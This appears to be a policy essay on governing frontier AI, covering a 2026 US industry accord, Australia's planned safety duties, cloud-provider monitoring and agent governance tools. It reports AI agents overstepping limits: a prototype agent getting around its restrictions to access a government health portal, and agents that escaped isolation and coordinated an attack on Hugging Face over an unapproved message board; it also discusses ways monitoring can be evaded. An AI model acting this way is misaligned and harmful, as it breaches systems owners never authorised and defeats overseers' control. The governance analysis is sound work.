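On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, which says that every company "training and deploying frontier models" should have strong internal controls. The accord does not yet settle which companies should have this duty, and it needs no compute or spending threshold because it is a promise by the companies that signed.

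Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. It also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the process. The duties therefore fall on the company, and the assessments mainly cover the controls it uses to monitor its models.

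One of the accord's promises depends heavily on the system around the model. The companies must ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which a model can do only through tools. But the outside auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, and a company could intend to run very weak tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. On the same day, an executive order required the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. If Congress later made the accord law, which its signatories say might make sense, it would also have to decide which other companies to include.

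Australia's plan followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the agent was a prototype model that got around its restrictions during training. OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, and then wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered this incident.

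On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would legislate duties for "frontier AI" companies that wish to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, and allow independent evaluation of those models. They would also have to report incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond to updated standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties and the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

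The plan looks like another hybrid, because the company again bears the duties but the government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". It has no threshold or draft law yet, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported in July that legislation was due in early 2027. If the final text keeps this description, it will share a weakness with the EU's definition, since a model can remain dangerous after better ones appear. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) adds that companies that deploy AI without developing frontier models are not the main target.

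The government's review of the incident also suggested creating a new crime. As Information Age describes it, a company could be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In the June incident, OpenAI had both developed the model and run the agent, so this wording would apply to the right company. If a customer's badly designed scaffold had caused the break-in, the wording would still apply to OpenAI and might not cover the customer.

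### Checks by computing services

Many developers that a spending trigger misses rent computing power from cloud providers. Some customers send requests to a model that the provider hosts, while others rent chips and run whatever model they like. A provider can see much more when it hosts the model.

One proposal is to make computing providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. This could expose a shell company, or a supposed drug firm that does no drug research, but it wouldn't reveal what a verified customer was doing. Ansari explains in *Beyond Training* that such checks suit training fairly well, because a few large, identifiable customers book long jobs. When people run models, their software sends huge numbers of small requests, and one person can spread them over many accounts.

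A provider could also monitor what customers do. Goemans and colleagues describe an automated filter that checks for a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, and keeps records for inspection only when it finds strong signs of that misuse. Another method is to look for unusual amounts of inference compute without examining the content. This might detect someone searching large amounts of code for security flaws, which is open to misuse and benefits greatly from extra compute. But Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that such a customer's usage would look unusual.

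A rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose an attacker runs a thousand copies of the 30-billion-parameter model all day, each writing 50 tokens a second. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes about 2.6 × 10^20 operations a day, which eight of the chips described earlier could perform. The attacker might need more chips, because agents also read a lot of text and chips are often less efficient at running models than at training them. But even ten times as many, about 75, would hardly look unusual to a large cloud provider.

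Goemans and colleagues think the methods work best together. Suppose 10 of a provider's million customers are planning an attack, and a content filter flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of innocent customers. It will flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Suppose also that 80 per cent of attackers use an unusual amount of computation, compared with 2 per cent of innocent customers. If the two signals are independent, about 7 attackers and 20 innocent customers will show both.

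In practice the signals wouldn't be independent, because honest security researchers also discuss software flaws and use a lot of computation. Brundage gives the example of heavy traffic about flaws in one open-source library, which could come from maintainers who want to fix them or from a government agency that plans to exploit them. The requests might look identical, so it would help to know who the customer was.

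Privacy is a serious objection. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. Goemans and colleagues report that critics have found customer checks incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. Providers that rent out chips might need new ways to check customers' work without reading it. Even then, Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially possible. Providers would also have to cooperate with one another, because a customer could divide a large job among several of them.

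Ansari is more optimistic about the technology. He rates twenty ways of governing AI while it runs, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. The rating concerns only whether a major provider uses the underlying technology, so the fifteen may not be ready for regulators to rely on. The ratings rest largely on his own judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty, agreed with him on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

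Ansari finds no method adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform may survive. His ratings apply to commercial services, so they are little evidence that the methods would work against people who use their own hardware. An attacker who needs only eight chips could buy a single server and avoid cloud providers.

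### Identifiers, access limits and communication between agents

Rules could instead apply to each running agent. Goemans and colleagues use "agent governance" for rules about what people delegate to agents and how agents interact. They draw partly on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) to describe shared technical arrangements for tracing agents, limiting their behaviour and managing communication between them. These arrangements can be used without first deciding whether an agent's model has crossed a capability threshold.

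An *identifier* is a unique label that lets others trace an agent's actions. To be useful after an accident, it should lead to a person or company that can stop the agent. If the agent that entered the Australian health portal had carried one, the portal's staff might have known in June whose it was, instead of waiting for OpenAI's message in September. But an agent bypassing its restrictions may not present its label, and a website can't always distinguish an unlabelled agent from ordinary software. The website could refuse all unlabelled visitors, but this would also block many harmless programs and people.

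Labels also need protection against forgery. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face signed their messages to prevent impersonation. Reliable identities can therefore help investigators after an incident, but they can also help agents cooperate in ways their operator did not want.

*Access limits* control what an agent can reach, such as the bank's live servers. A limit enforced by software outside the agent applies whichever model or scaffold the bank uses, and an inspector can check it without measuring the agent's ability. But a very capable agent may find a flaw in the enforcement. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example. An operator who intends harm would have no reason to set limits, so this approach is mainly useful against accidents and loss of control.

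Rules for *communication between agents* could require them to exchange messages in agreed formats, through channels that their operators can record and interrupt. Such records might have revealed the attack on Hugging Face as hundreds of agents began to join it. But those agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't provided, so a rule about approved channels would have helped only if OpenAI had blocked the others. Recording messages also wouldn't reveal coordination that doesn't use them. For example, the pricing programs at German petrol stations could keep prices high by reacting to one another's prices.

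Goemans and colleagues propose starting with better tests of how groups of agents collude or fail to coordinate. The results would help operators decide which limits are worth imposing. For example, if a dangerous group formed only when agents could share files, an operator might block file-sharing but still allow ordinary messages.
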